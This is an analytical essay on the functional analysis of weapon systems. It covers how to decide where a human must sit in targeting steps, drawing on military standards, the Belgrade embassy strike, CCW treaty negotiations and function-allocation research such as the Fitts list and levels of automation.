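# Functional analysis of weapon systems: deciding where a human must sit

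## Why the analysis starts with the weapon's function

Functional analysis is a systems engineering method in which analysts describe what a system must do, step by step, before anyone decides who or what will do each step. For a weapon, the steps include searching an area, detecting objects, identifying them, selecting one as a target and engaging it (applying force to it). A machine can do some steps alone, a person does others, and for some a person watches a machine. Analysts use the analysis to decide which arrangement makes sense for each step and to check that any person involved can do the job.

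The method bears on a long argument about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s. One example he gives is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships that can run by algorithm. Governments have discussed how to regulate these weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, agreed to keep working for another two years but did not open negotiations on binding rules, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The term is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions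 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon that is pushing AI into its weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The usual reassurance is that there will be "a human in the loop" of decision and action, but some lawyers define the phrase so broadly that it includes a person who only monitors. In 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had revised that April foresees future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The two statements need not conflict, since the official was describing present practice. Under the broad definition, though, the official could give the same assurance after such systems came into use.

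In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement, so a human counts as in the loop whether awake or asleep at the switch. The Army's C-RAM gun system, for example, automatically detects and tracks incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. An operator has a short time to certify the target before the gun fires hundreds of rounds to shoot it down. A former operator described the work as pressing a button to authorise the weapon, and thought it was close to the limit of what people can react to.

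A collision at sea shows the same gap between being present and being able to act. On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. Sailors were at the controls throughout, but the ship's touch-screen steering system was in a backup mode that let one station take the steering from another unilaterally. Control had passed inadvertently from the helm to a neighbouring station, and the confused crew failed to recover it in time. The Navy's investigators blamed complacency and the crew's poor knowledge of the equipment. According to DiNapoli, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the equipment's design had made those errors more likely.

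Three questions help tell a workable human role from a nominal one. What is the system's function? Where does a person fit in it? What attention and information does the person need to act appropriately there?

The order of the questions matters because each answer determines what the next question is about. DiNapoli uses adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, to show that whether the driver is in the loop depends on which process one has in mind. The driver is in the loop if the function is driving the car, since the driver steers and sets the speed, but if the function is keeping a safe distance, the device does it and the driver only watches. It makes sense to ask what the driver needs only after the function has been specified. A driver whose job is to brake when the sensor misses a stationary lorry needs a clear view ahead and a way to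 tell in time that the car is not going to brake. A designer who started with a rule that drivers must stay alert might fit a chime that keeps the driver awake but still provide no sign that the sensor has failed.

### Approval, veto and activation

In an approval role, the weapon attacks only after a person says yes, which is what most people mean by "in the loop". In a veto role, or "on the loop", a person called an overseer watches the weapon, which attacks unless the overseer stops it in time. People call an operator "out of the loop" if they activate the weapon and have no part in what follows.

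In practice, approval and veto differ when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted or the radio link has dropped. A weapon that needs approval then holds its fire, which may let a missile through, whereas one subject only to a veto carries on and may attack an airliner. Which default is better depends on what the weapon is for, so this choice also has to start with the weapon's function.

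A single weapon can fall into all three of these classes at different steps, so one label for the whole weapon leaves out the other two. The roboticist Ryan Gariepy gives Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, as examples in *What are the implications of new and emerging technologies*, an interview with the New York office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), a German political foundation. People are in the loop in the sense that they switch these systems on and off, and they are on the loop while they observe the systems running. They do not control each shell or interceptor that the systems fire, so no person has a part in that step.

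The labels are even harder to apply to newer systems. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside piloted fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, compared the pilot's role to calling plays in American football, which sounds like an approval role. But DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. Kendall and Rasmussen may well agree about what the pilot does and disagree only about where the loop begins.

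In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. That is true of every weapon, even a landmine, so the phrase "human in the loop" cannot help anyone choose between designs. Deveraux would also stop using the loop to guide how weapons are employed, and wants policy to state what human judgment must go into the use of a weapon before anyone activates it.

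The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Deveraux found the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times in this short document, but little explanation of what it requires of a commander about to use such a weapon. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

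Besides finding the step at which the person sits, the analysis must check that a person can do the job. Gariepy says that a weapon someone stands ready to interrupt at any moment is technically under human control, but not yet under *meaningful* human control, the term many diplomats and campaigners use for the demand that people have real control over force. Meaningful control requires a role that accommodates human limits, such as reaction times and attention spans. Gariepy's example is the safety driver of a self-driving car, who had to monitor it for hours and intervene if necessary. The driver's attention lapsed, and the car killed someone crossing the road. Gariepy calls it impossible to pay attention for so long in those conditions. One crash is weak evidence that it is impossible, but it does show that a person assigned to stop a system may fail to do so when needed.

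Gariepy would also have people ask where a weapon may use force, how much, with how much authority and for how long. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2020), working with the International Committee of the Red Cross, organizes the subject similarly, by who exercises control, over what, when and how. The answers will differ from weapon to weapon, which is why Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against any uniform rule of human control. They think a milder form of control might be enough for some systems that defend against incoming missiles but quite inadequate for a weapon that picks targets of opportunity among civilians.

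### The order of work in MIL-STD-46855A

The Department of Defense standard *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (MIL-STD-46855A, 2011) gives military engineers a procedure for placing people in systems. It covers everything from small items of equipment to major systems. Human engineering here means fitting equipment and tasks to the abilities of the people who will use them.

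The analysis begins with the functions that the system must perform to achieve its objectives in the environments where it will operate. Analysts then trace how information flows through those functions, including every decision. At this stage, the Department of Defense tells them to assume no particular hardware or software and no "predetermined level of human involvement". For a gun that defends a ship, an analyst might write "decide whether the approaching object is hostile", list the information required, and leave open whether a sailor or a computer makes the decision. If the analyst instead wrote "operator confirms that the object is hostile", the design would get a screen and a button, and nobody would have reason to ask whether an operator could confirm this from the information on the screen.

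Analysts next define the plausible human roles, such as decision maker and monitor, and estimate people's productivity, workload, accuracy, rate and delay in each information function. They make comparable estimates for the equipment. They then allocate the functions to hardware, software or people through trade-off studies that consider known constraints, expected performance, cost and the risk to the mission of a wrong allocation. If a project reuses a subsystem from an older design, analysts must check the automation choices already built into it. Designs must also give people enough support that they seldom have to decide under uncertainty, time stress or heavy workload, which is hard to achieve in any weapon.

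Analysts break the functions that involve people into tasks only after allocation. The Department of Defense has them compare how long each task takes with the time available, identify which tasks must be done in sequence and which happen at the same time, and allow for the effects of long, continuous operations. They examine critical tasks more closely, starting with the information the operator needs and the information the operator has. If the role demands more than the intended users can do, analysts must record the gap and a way to close it.

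A procedure that starts with no assumed level of human involvement can still require a person to make certain decisions. Allocation takes account of known constraints, and a legal or political rule that a person must make a decision can be one of them. Someone who believes that a person must approve every attack may still distrust the procedure, but that distrust seems misplaced. The later task analysis tests whether a person can carry out what the rule requires. If not, engineers have to change the design, or commanders have to change how they use the weapon.

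MIL-STD-46855A dates from 24 May 2011, and catalogues still list it as current. The Department of Defense validated it in February 2016 and again in December 2020. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a broader standard, *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023). In September 2021 the Department of Defense adopted an earlier edition as its preferred basis for contracts on human systems integration, a field that includes safety as well as human engineering. MIL-STD-46855A is limited as a safeguard because it binds a contractor only where a contract cites it, and the Department of Defense allows the purchasing office to invoke it selectively.

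### Performance, law and morality

Some constraints on allocation come from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others. Its most relevant rules here are distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify their targets and to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.

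People have to make several judgments about a target, and these belong at different steps in the weapon's operation. Whether a vehicle is a tank or a tractor may become clear only from a sensor image seconds before impact. A commander should know the military advantage of destroying it before launch, but the person watching the image may never learn it. A rule that puts one human at one point in the process can therefore put that person where some of the relevant facts are missing.

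Legal duties are only one kind of reason for giving a person a role. Roff and Moyes (2021) find that worries about autonomy in a weapon's critical functions, which they take to be identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them, are ethical, legal, operational and diplomatic. DiNapoli cites three law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles for humans in automated decisions. Several concern performance, with people correcting the machine's errors, taking over or shutting it down when it fails, or deliberately slowing it. Others concern law or morality, as when a person gives reasons for a decision, protects the dignity of those it affects or bears liability for it. Another is to preserve human jobs.

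Trials can refute the claim that a human overseer is needed to catch errors, by showing that the system makes no more errors without one, but they cannot refute the view that a machine should never decide to kill. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, treats whether a machine should ever make that decision as the critical moral question. He would not accept a token human either. In his argument, as DiNapoli reports it, a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person is accountable for it and has had enough time to deliberate. Moralists therefore need to know how much time and information the person actually has, as much as engineers do.

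## Describing what the weapon does, step by step

To state a weapon's function, an analyst has to specify five things: the effect its users want, the kind of target, the surroundings, how long the weapon will operate and what should make it stop. Most of these can be worked out from "Destroy incoming missiles", the function of a naval gun such as Phalanx. The crew wants to keep the missile from reaching the ship. The target is small and fast, and can be recognised by its course. The surroundings are a few kilometres of air around a warship, the firing lasts seconds, and the gun can stop once the missile has broken up or turned out to be heading elsewhere. The statement still needs work, because a friendly aircraft returning to the fleet can also fly fast towards the ship. But a short statement does less harm when the targets are things like enemy missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians,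 and militaries have so far aimed automated weapons mainly at such targets, as the law professor Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The instruction "Find and attack vehicles in this area" leaves most decisions open. It covers ambulances and tractors. The users may want to destroy a whole unit or only to block a road, for which hitting one vehicle might be enough. The area may contain a village. The weapon may circle for hours, and the instruction doesn't specify whether it should stop if refugees take to the road or the two sides agree a ceasefire in that time.

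The kind of target also matters in law. A tank is a military objective by nature, because of what it is, whereas a lorry or a school becomes one only through its location, use or planned use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends that a treaty restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and prohibit those that target people directly. Under that restriction, a weapon's target category could be "tanks" but not "vehicles".

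A fuller statement might read: "Disable up to two rocket launchers of this type in this valley between two and four in the morning. Break off on recall, or if people gather near the launcher." Each clause creates a requirement for the designer. To break off when people gather, the weapon needs a sensor that can pick out people in the dark. If it must also break off on recall, the designer has to decide what it does when the radio link fails.

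### From detection to assessment

Armed forces have a standard way to divide an attack on a target that appears at short notice into steps. They find something that might be a target, fix its position and identity, track it, target it (decide whether and how to attack), engage it and assess the result. NATO adds another step, "exploit", which means using what the attack reveals. The table applies the other six steps to the weapon that hunts rocket launchers. It leaves out who makes each decision, since that is chosen later.

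| Step | Input | Decision | Output | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Camera, radar or radio signals from the valley | Is there anything here that could be a target? | A detection | Missing a launcher under trees |
| Fix | The detection, a closer look, a map | What is it, and where exactly? | A position and a label such as "launcher" | Taking a tractor for a launcher |
| Track | Repeated readings of its position | Is this the same object as a moment ago? | A continuous track | Switching to a bus as the two pass each other |
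| Target | The track and label, the rules for the mission, signs of civilians, the launcher's military value | May this object be attacked, is it worth attacking now, and with what? | An order to attack, wait or leave it alone | Overlooking people in the house next door |
| Engage | The order and the latest track | When to fire, and is there any reason to break off? | Force on the target | Firing after the launcher has moved |
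| Assess | Images from after the attack | Did it work, and is another attack needed? | A report, and a decision to stop or go on | Attacking a wreck while rescuers are at work |

An error in one step carries into the steps below it in the table. If the weapon misidentifies a tractor as a launcher in the fix step, good tracking and accurate fire only make it more certain that the tractor's driver dies. A later step can catch the mistake only if it brings in new information. Someone who makes the targeting decision from a map that shows only a symbol and the words "launcher, 90 per cent" can't see the plough that would identify the vehicle as a tractor.

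Weapons in service perform different steps in the table. According to Sari, Phalanx works without operator input from searching for a target to assessing whether it has destroyed it, though its function is very narrow. Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, searches its area for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks when it finds a match. The match serves as approval, so most of the steps the table lists under "target" either happen before launch or do not happen. A bomb that steers to coordinates only engages the target. A landmine reacts to whatever sets it off, without comparing possible targets.

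### Measurements and judgements

Some decisions in the table are questions of fact, such as whether an object is three or four kilometres away, or whether it has launch tubes on its back. Engineers can test a machine on these against known cases and count the errors. Other decisions require legal or tactical judgement. No instrument can measure whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, or whether a launcher is worth the last missile.

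Most steps involve both questions that tests can answer and questions of judgement. Software may report a 90 per cent chance that an object is a launcher, and trials can show whether nine in ten objects with that score are launchers. Deciding whether nine in ten is enough to open fire takes judgement, and the answer could differ between an empty desert and the edge of a village. A designer who fixes the threshold at 90 per cent has made that judgement for every later attack, perhaps without noticing.

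Sari finds a similar mixture in the duty to verify targets, which falls under the rule of precaution. He divides the work into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and identifying the particular person or object. Lawyers can settle in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that does not establish whether the object now in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari argues that the duty concerns this particular object, so nobody can fully discharge it when activating a weapon that will find its own targets.

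When people make a judgement in advance, the weapon may only need to make a measurement. Harpy's users, for example, decide before launch that certain signals belong to enemy air defences, so the weapon only has to recognise those signals. But the users' judgement may depend on facts that can change. If the enemy has moved the radar next to a hospital, its signal still matches. An analyst should therefore record when people made each judgement, what they assumed, and at which step the weapon applies it.

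### Where the analysis begins

The table starts when a sensor detects something, and that starting point affects the answer. If the analysis of the bomb that steers to coordinates covers only its flight, the function is "hit this point", and the bomb can go wrong only by missing. If the analysis also covers the weeks of staff work that produced the coordinates, it includes people finding, fixing and choosing a target long before take-off, and they could have made a mistake at any of those steps.

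Whether a weapon "selects" its targets by itself also depends on where the boundary lies. Sari points out that if selecting includes the operator's choice of a category, such as enemy rocket launchers, then it is not fully automated. If selecting means only searching for a particular launcher, the weapon does all of it, but only because the definition leaves out the operator's choice.

In a disputed case from Libya, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones were reportedly used against retreating forces in March 2020. A UN panel credited the drones with a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that, even at face value, the panel's account does not establish that they carried out the whole process of developing and approving targets. They might have found their own targets in the narrow sense but still depended on people for the rest of the process.

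Ekelhof (2018) argues for a wide boundary in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*. Ekelhof took part in targeting courses and wargames and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners to learn how they apply NATO's published doctrine. In that doctrine, targeting is a cycle of six phases. The commander first sets objectives. Staff then analyse possible targets, check them and rank the approved ones on a list. They match each target with a suitable means, which need not be a weapon. Commanders assign forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the results. Before the cycle begins, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political leadership, has already approved broad sets of targets.

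Ekelhof concludes that people exercise control throughout this cycle, so looking only at the weapon misses much of it. Ekelhof says intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. New software in their offices could weaken human control even if no weapon became more autonomous. It could also strengthen control by giving people a better picture of the situation. Ekelhof would therefore shift the debate from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting.

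Sari's reading of NATO's 2021 doctrine gives more detail about where the control lies. Staff start with a large pool of possible targets and narrow it by applying one set of criteria after another. They check the accuracy and age of the intelligence, ask whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack, and put some places on a no-strike list. The commander approves a final list in order of priority. Those who carry out the attack must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. When targets appear at short notice, staff apply the same kinds of criteria more quickly and less formally.

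### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. In July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the intended target had been the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. The Chinese government did not accept that the attack was a mistake.

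According to Tenet, the CIA had the target agency's street address but not its exact position. An officer estimated the position from building numbers on nearby streets, using a method meant for cross-country navigation, and identified the wrong building. The reviewers who should have caught the error checked databases that still listed the embassy at its old address, although it had moved in 1996. An intelligence officer came to doubt whether it was the right building and phoned to say so, but the attack went ahead.

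In the table's terms, the error was a measurement error at the "fix" step. A lawyer might have correctly judged the procurement agency to be a military objective, but that would not have helped the people in the embassy. The bombs did not malfunction, and Sari notes that bombs of this type cannot select targets. An analyst who began with the bomber's flight would find a crew on board and no step that had failed. A crew dropping such bombs at night also had little means of learning whose building stood at the coordinates, so requiring human approval at release would probably not have saved the embassy.

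The case supports Ekelhof's claim that control has to cover the preparation of an attack. It gives less support to measuring control by the number of people involved in that preparation, since several reviews that rely on the same outdated databases may be little better than one. To find this weakness, an analyst would have to ask what information each reviewer had that the previous one lacked.

The bombs in this case hit a fixed building at coordinates that people had chosen, so the case does not show that the steps at the weapon matter less. A weapon that searches for vehicles can hit a bus even if every earlier step was faultless, because nobody could have checked the bus before the weapon found it. The analysis of such a weapon has to include both the staff work and what happens after launch, however careful the targeting process was.

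### Which functions are critical

Those who want rules for autonomous weapons have to decide which steps the rules should cover. Few people object to modern weapons steering themselves and testing their own equipment. In 2014 the ICRC proposed concentrating on "critical functions", the automated functions that raise legal or ethical concerns. It listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In 2015 it counted searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selecting.

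This approach keeps the discussion away from autopilots, but it gives no test for whether a further function is critical. Ekelhof observes that people mostly call a function critical because of its causal link to death and destruction, and that they look for such functions in the weapon. Yet staff select targets during several phases of the cycle, often with no direct connection to a weapon. If a causal link to deaths makes a function critical, then estimating the position of a building in Belgrade was critical, and perhaps updating the database was too. The test then covers so many steps that it no longer separates those that need special rules from the rest.

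Governments have also disagreed about what the listed functions are. According to Sari, the United Kingdom held in 2018 that Phalanx can detect a target using parameters its controller specifies, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. Under the ICRC's 2015 definition, detecting is part of selecting, so Phalanx looks much more like a weapon that selects targets, even if the two accounts agree on everything the gun does.

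The group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) disagreed over whether its draft description of these weapons should list "identify" as a separate function. In May 2025 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reduced the list of functions to "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting includes identifying. Many delegations approved because a short list leaves fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification is a separate phase of targeting, and feared that the shorter wording would make it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from other systems.

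Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reports that delegations discussed new wording from the ICRC on the last day of their September session. The ICRC had earlier treated identifying a target as part of selecting it, but now proposed to name and define it separately. Under the proposed definition, a system identifies a target by scanning its surroundings and matching a person or object to a predetermined profile. The group's next draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), accordingly covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, but it did not define "identify". Under the draft, a weapon can still fit this description when an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

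Sari counts at least five senses of "identify" in the talks. For a launcher in a valley, the word could mean noticing that something is there, matching it to a stored profile, or confirming that it is the specific launcher someone sent the weapon to destroy. It could also mean drawing up the profile beforehand, or concluding that the launcher is a lawful target. A machine can do the matching, while people draw up the profile. Two delegations could therefore agree that a weapon must "identify" its target but have different steps in mind.

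Selecting is easier to separate from identifying in theory than in practice. Sari suggests that if the two are distinct, identifying must mean finding out what something is, while selecting means choosing it over the alternatives. But people make such choices at many points, from approving a category of targets to ranking them, so neither function is fully automated, even in an autonomous weapon.

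The word "and" matters too, because if a weapon must identify, select and engage without a person to count as autonomous, a manufacturer could escape the description by giving a person a nominal part in one function. Having someone click "yes" to every target the machine proposes might be enough. Delegations that favoured "and" reasonably worried that a looser list would catch homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. A U.S. Senate bill would go so far as to treat a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets by itself, provided that it is meant to engage only targets a human operator has already selected.

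The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as the chair told a later meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They kept the three verbs, describing these systems as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report.

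Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25, which contains the description. In an automatic United Nations transcript of that session, the chair explains that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, and the group had declined to adopt wording based on the purpose of its design or its primary function. A system is not excluded because people have chosen a category of targets and left the system to find the targets within it. The chair distinguished such a category from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, which the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. In the June draft, a system fell outside the description when people had determined the specific target or group in this way.

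Suppose an officer spots a column of six launchers and sends a weapon against it. On the chair's reading, the weapon seems to fall outside the description, even if it selects which of the six to hit. If the officer instead sends it to attack any launchers it finds in the valley, it falls within the description. Both missions could use the same weapon with the same software, which is awkward because the description is supposed to depend on what the weapon can do.

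In Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also objects that three years of work on the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts the description among the report's positive elements, along with its affirmation that human control and judgment are needed to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch regrets that the experts dropped references to design and development and to predictability and reliability. The report is not binding, and the chair called the description a working one. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), governments agreed in November to two more years of work, which should produce an instrument and a recommendation on whether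 to make it binding.

Sari, writing before the final session, favoured returning to "select and engage", with identifying as part of selecting. Sari's more useful question is which parts of selection people complete before activating the weapon and which they leave to it. That seems right for functional analysis, though diplomats still need some boundary for a treaty. An analyst can answer the question for Harpy without first settling what "identify" means. People compile the library of hostile signals and choose the search area before launch, and the weapon then searches for signals and matches them against the library. The analyst can also look for a step that checks what is next to the radar, and may find that neither the people nor the weapon performs it.

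## Dividing the steps between people and machines

Once analysts have listed the steps in a weapon's operation, they can assign each one to a person, a machine or both. Engineers call this function allocation. They have disagreed about how to do it since the first method appeared in 1951, and they developed many of their methods for aviation and nuclear power.

### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that listed 11 statements about what people and machines each do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, people were better than the machines of the day at noticing faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning inductively and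 exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, doing routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

A designer who followed the list literally would give each step to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. In a weapon used against rocket launchers in a valley, a person would pick the launcher out of a cluttered image and judge whether to attack, and a machine would track the launcher and steer towards it.

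The report anticipates that its comparison will date, and states that it cannot predict what future machines will do. Two of the human advantages it lists, perceiving patterns and remembering large amounts of information, already look doubtful. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review prompted by new reactor designs, observes that AI now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. The list also ignores tasks that neither people nor machines do well, which may include telling a fighter from a farmer through a drone's camera at dusk. A comparison would still rank one above the other, when the better conclusion might be that the weapon should not attack people at all.

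Nehemiah Jordan raised a deeper objection in 1963. He accepted the facts in the list but denied that people and machines were comparable in the way the list required. To compare them, a designer has to describe the person in machine terms, such as speed and accuracy, which makes the person look like a slow and unreliable machine. Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary, so designers should ask what each adds to a task they do together. Software might find every vehicle in the valley within seconds, and a person might notice that the men around one of them are loading hay. A designer who asks which is better at "identifying launchers" overlooks that they catch different mistakes.

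De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They think it captures the main regularity in automation, which is that designers automate a function when a machine does it better. They also cite a 1997 review in which practitioners still used the list, or a variant of it, more than any other allocation technique. But they say the theory's purpose is to explain allocations that designers have already made, not to guide new ones, which is most of what a weapon designer would want from it.

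### Levels of automation

A designer can also give a machine part of a step. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, which the paper describes on a scale of ten levels. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, also sets out this scale in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014).

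| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
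| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

At level 5 the human approves an action, and at level 6 the human can veto it. The four stages also show whether the steps before that decision are automated. For example, two weapons might both need an operator's approval to fire, but one shows the operator raw video of a valley and the other shows a red box labeled "launcher". Both are at level 5 for the decision, but the second has also automated the analysis, so its operator may be approving a conclusion without seeing much of what led to it.

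Parasuraman and colleagues judge an allocation mainly by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors come second. They also warn that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise cites considerable research showing that people's performance depends on which part of a task a machine takes over.

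The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, plus the job of watching the machine. Because the machine does the ordinary work, people lose the skills they will need when it fails. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military AI, Schraagen pairs this with what the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum: as automation improves, people become less likely to be able to take over from it.

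Dekker and Woods (2002) conclude that "who does what" lists cannot work, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. For example, a gunner who has spent an hour searching the sky, tracking aircraft and deciding whether to fire knows what normal traffic looks like and may notice that one aircraft is behaving oddly. If a machine takes over the searching and tracking, the analyst's table still lists the gunner's remaining step as "decide whether to fire", but the decision is harder because the gunner has not been watching the traffic.

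Dekker and Woods would have analysts ask how to make people and machines get along, instead of who does what. That goes too far for weapons, because a court or a commander may need to know who decided to attack. Their argument still gives analysts a reason to re-examine each human step whenever they automate a neighbouring one.

### Five requirements for an allocation

In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) set out five requirements that any allocation should meet, rather than looking for the best one. They based the requirements on a review of what has gone wrong with earlier allocations. Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, recommended applying them to weapons in a 2016 article in the magazine *Technology and Society*. As an example, suppose that six drones are searching the valley for launchers and that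 one operator must approve each attack.

Each function must be assigned to a human or machine capable of performing it. An operator who must approve attacks based only on a symbol on a map cannot do so adequately, however alert they are. Designers can easily break this requirement when they automate as much as the technology permits, because people are then given whatever functions remain, whether or not they are good at them.

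An agent must also be able to perform all its functions together. An operator who needs thirty seconds to check an image and receives one every ten minutes has a light load, but would be overloaded if five drones found something in the same minute. Feigh and Pritchett compare such peaks to those of a fire station, which needs enough staff for emergencies, not just ordinary days. They also want each agent's functions to form a coherent job. Managing batteries and radio frequencies between approvals, for example, would not help the operator judge the next image.

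Third, the allocation must work with a reasonable amount of teamwork. Dividing a task between a person and a machine creates new work. If a drone identifies launchers and a person approves attacks, the drone has to send an image, keep tracking the launcher while it waits, and receive the answer. The operator has to notice the request and work out which drone sent it. A list of steps from finding a target to assessing the damage leaves out this work, so the analyst has to add it and then check again that the operator can manage everything.

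An allocation must also support the dynamics of the work, meaning how events and actions affect one another over time. Feigh and Pritchett describe an aircraft in which the pilot controls the pitch and an automatic system controls the throttle. Pitch and speed affect each other, so when the system changes the speed, the pilot has to compensate. Similarly, if a launcher drives off while the operator is studying it, the drone could turn to keep it in view and change the picture just as the operator is making out the people beside it. Designers may discover such effects only in simulations or real operations. The allocation should also let people adapt. If the software makes the operator answer requests in order of arrival, the operator can't deal first with the launcher that is about to fire.

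Designers should decide deliberately and early which steps to give to people and which to machines. Once a company has built the drones, screens and software, moving a step between them may cost so much that the customer tries to make up for a poor division with training and procedures instead.

Canellas and Haga point out that these requirements concern performance, not ethics. They leave open whether a weapon needs a person, provided that the whole team upholds the laws of war. They would apply equally if a treaty allowed only people to engage targets. The operator in the valley would then still have to handle five requests in a minute, and if that proved impossible, the army would need more operators or fewer drones.

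### How the roles depend on each other

The requirements specify what an acceptable allocation looks like but not how to find one. In 2019, Roth, Sushereba and Militello reviewed methods for finding one, with highly autonomous machines such as uncrewed aircraft in mind. They found that most projects had used a single method, and recommended combining four activities: analysing what the work demands, exploring different ways to distribute it, examining how the people and machines depend on each other, and weighing the alternatives.

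To examine interdependence, analysts ask what each side needs from the other at every step and what happens if it doesn't arrive. Roth and colleagues want them to ask this about unexpected conditions as well as routine ones. In routine conditions, the operator of the six drones needs a clear image and the drone needs the operator's answer. If the radio link fails, the drone needs an instruction it received in advance. If a drone's camera ices over, the operator needs to know that the camera is causing the blur on the screen. An allocation that assigns "identify" to the drone and "approve" to the operator covers neither failure, even though it looks complete.

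When the link is poor, requiring the operator's approval may let launchers escape, while giving the operator only a veto may let a mistaken attack go ahead. The operator could instead choose a particular launcher before sending the drone, which removes the need for a late approval but works only if someone has already found the launcher. Listing the functions lets designers see these trade-offs but does not settle which option is best.

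Dickerson and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the methods that have become available since 1983. They began with 8,729 works and narrowed them to 123. About 39 per cent of these used qualitative methods, which describe possible divisions of work without requiring measurements of how the people and machines perform. About 24 per cent used quantitative methods and 27 per cent used both. They found no meaningful shift towards measurement over the years.

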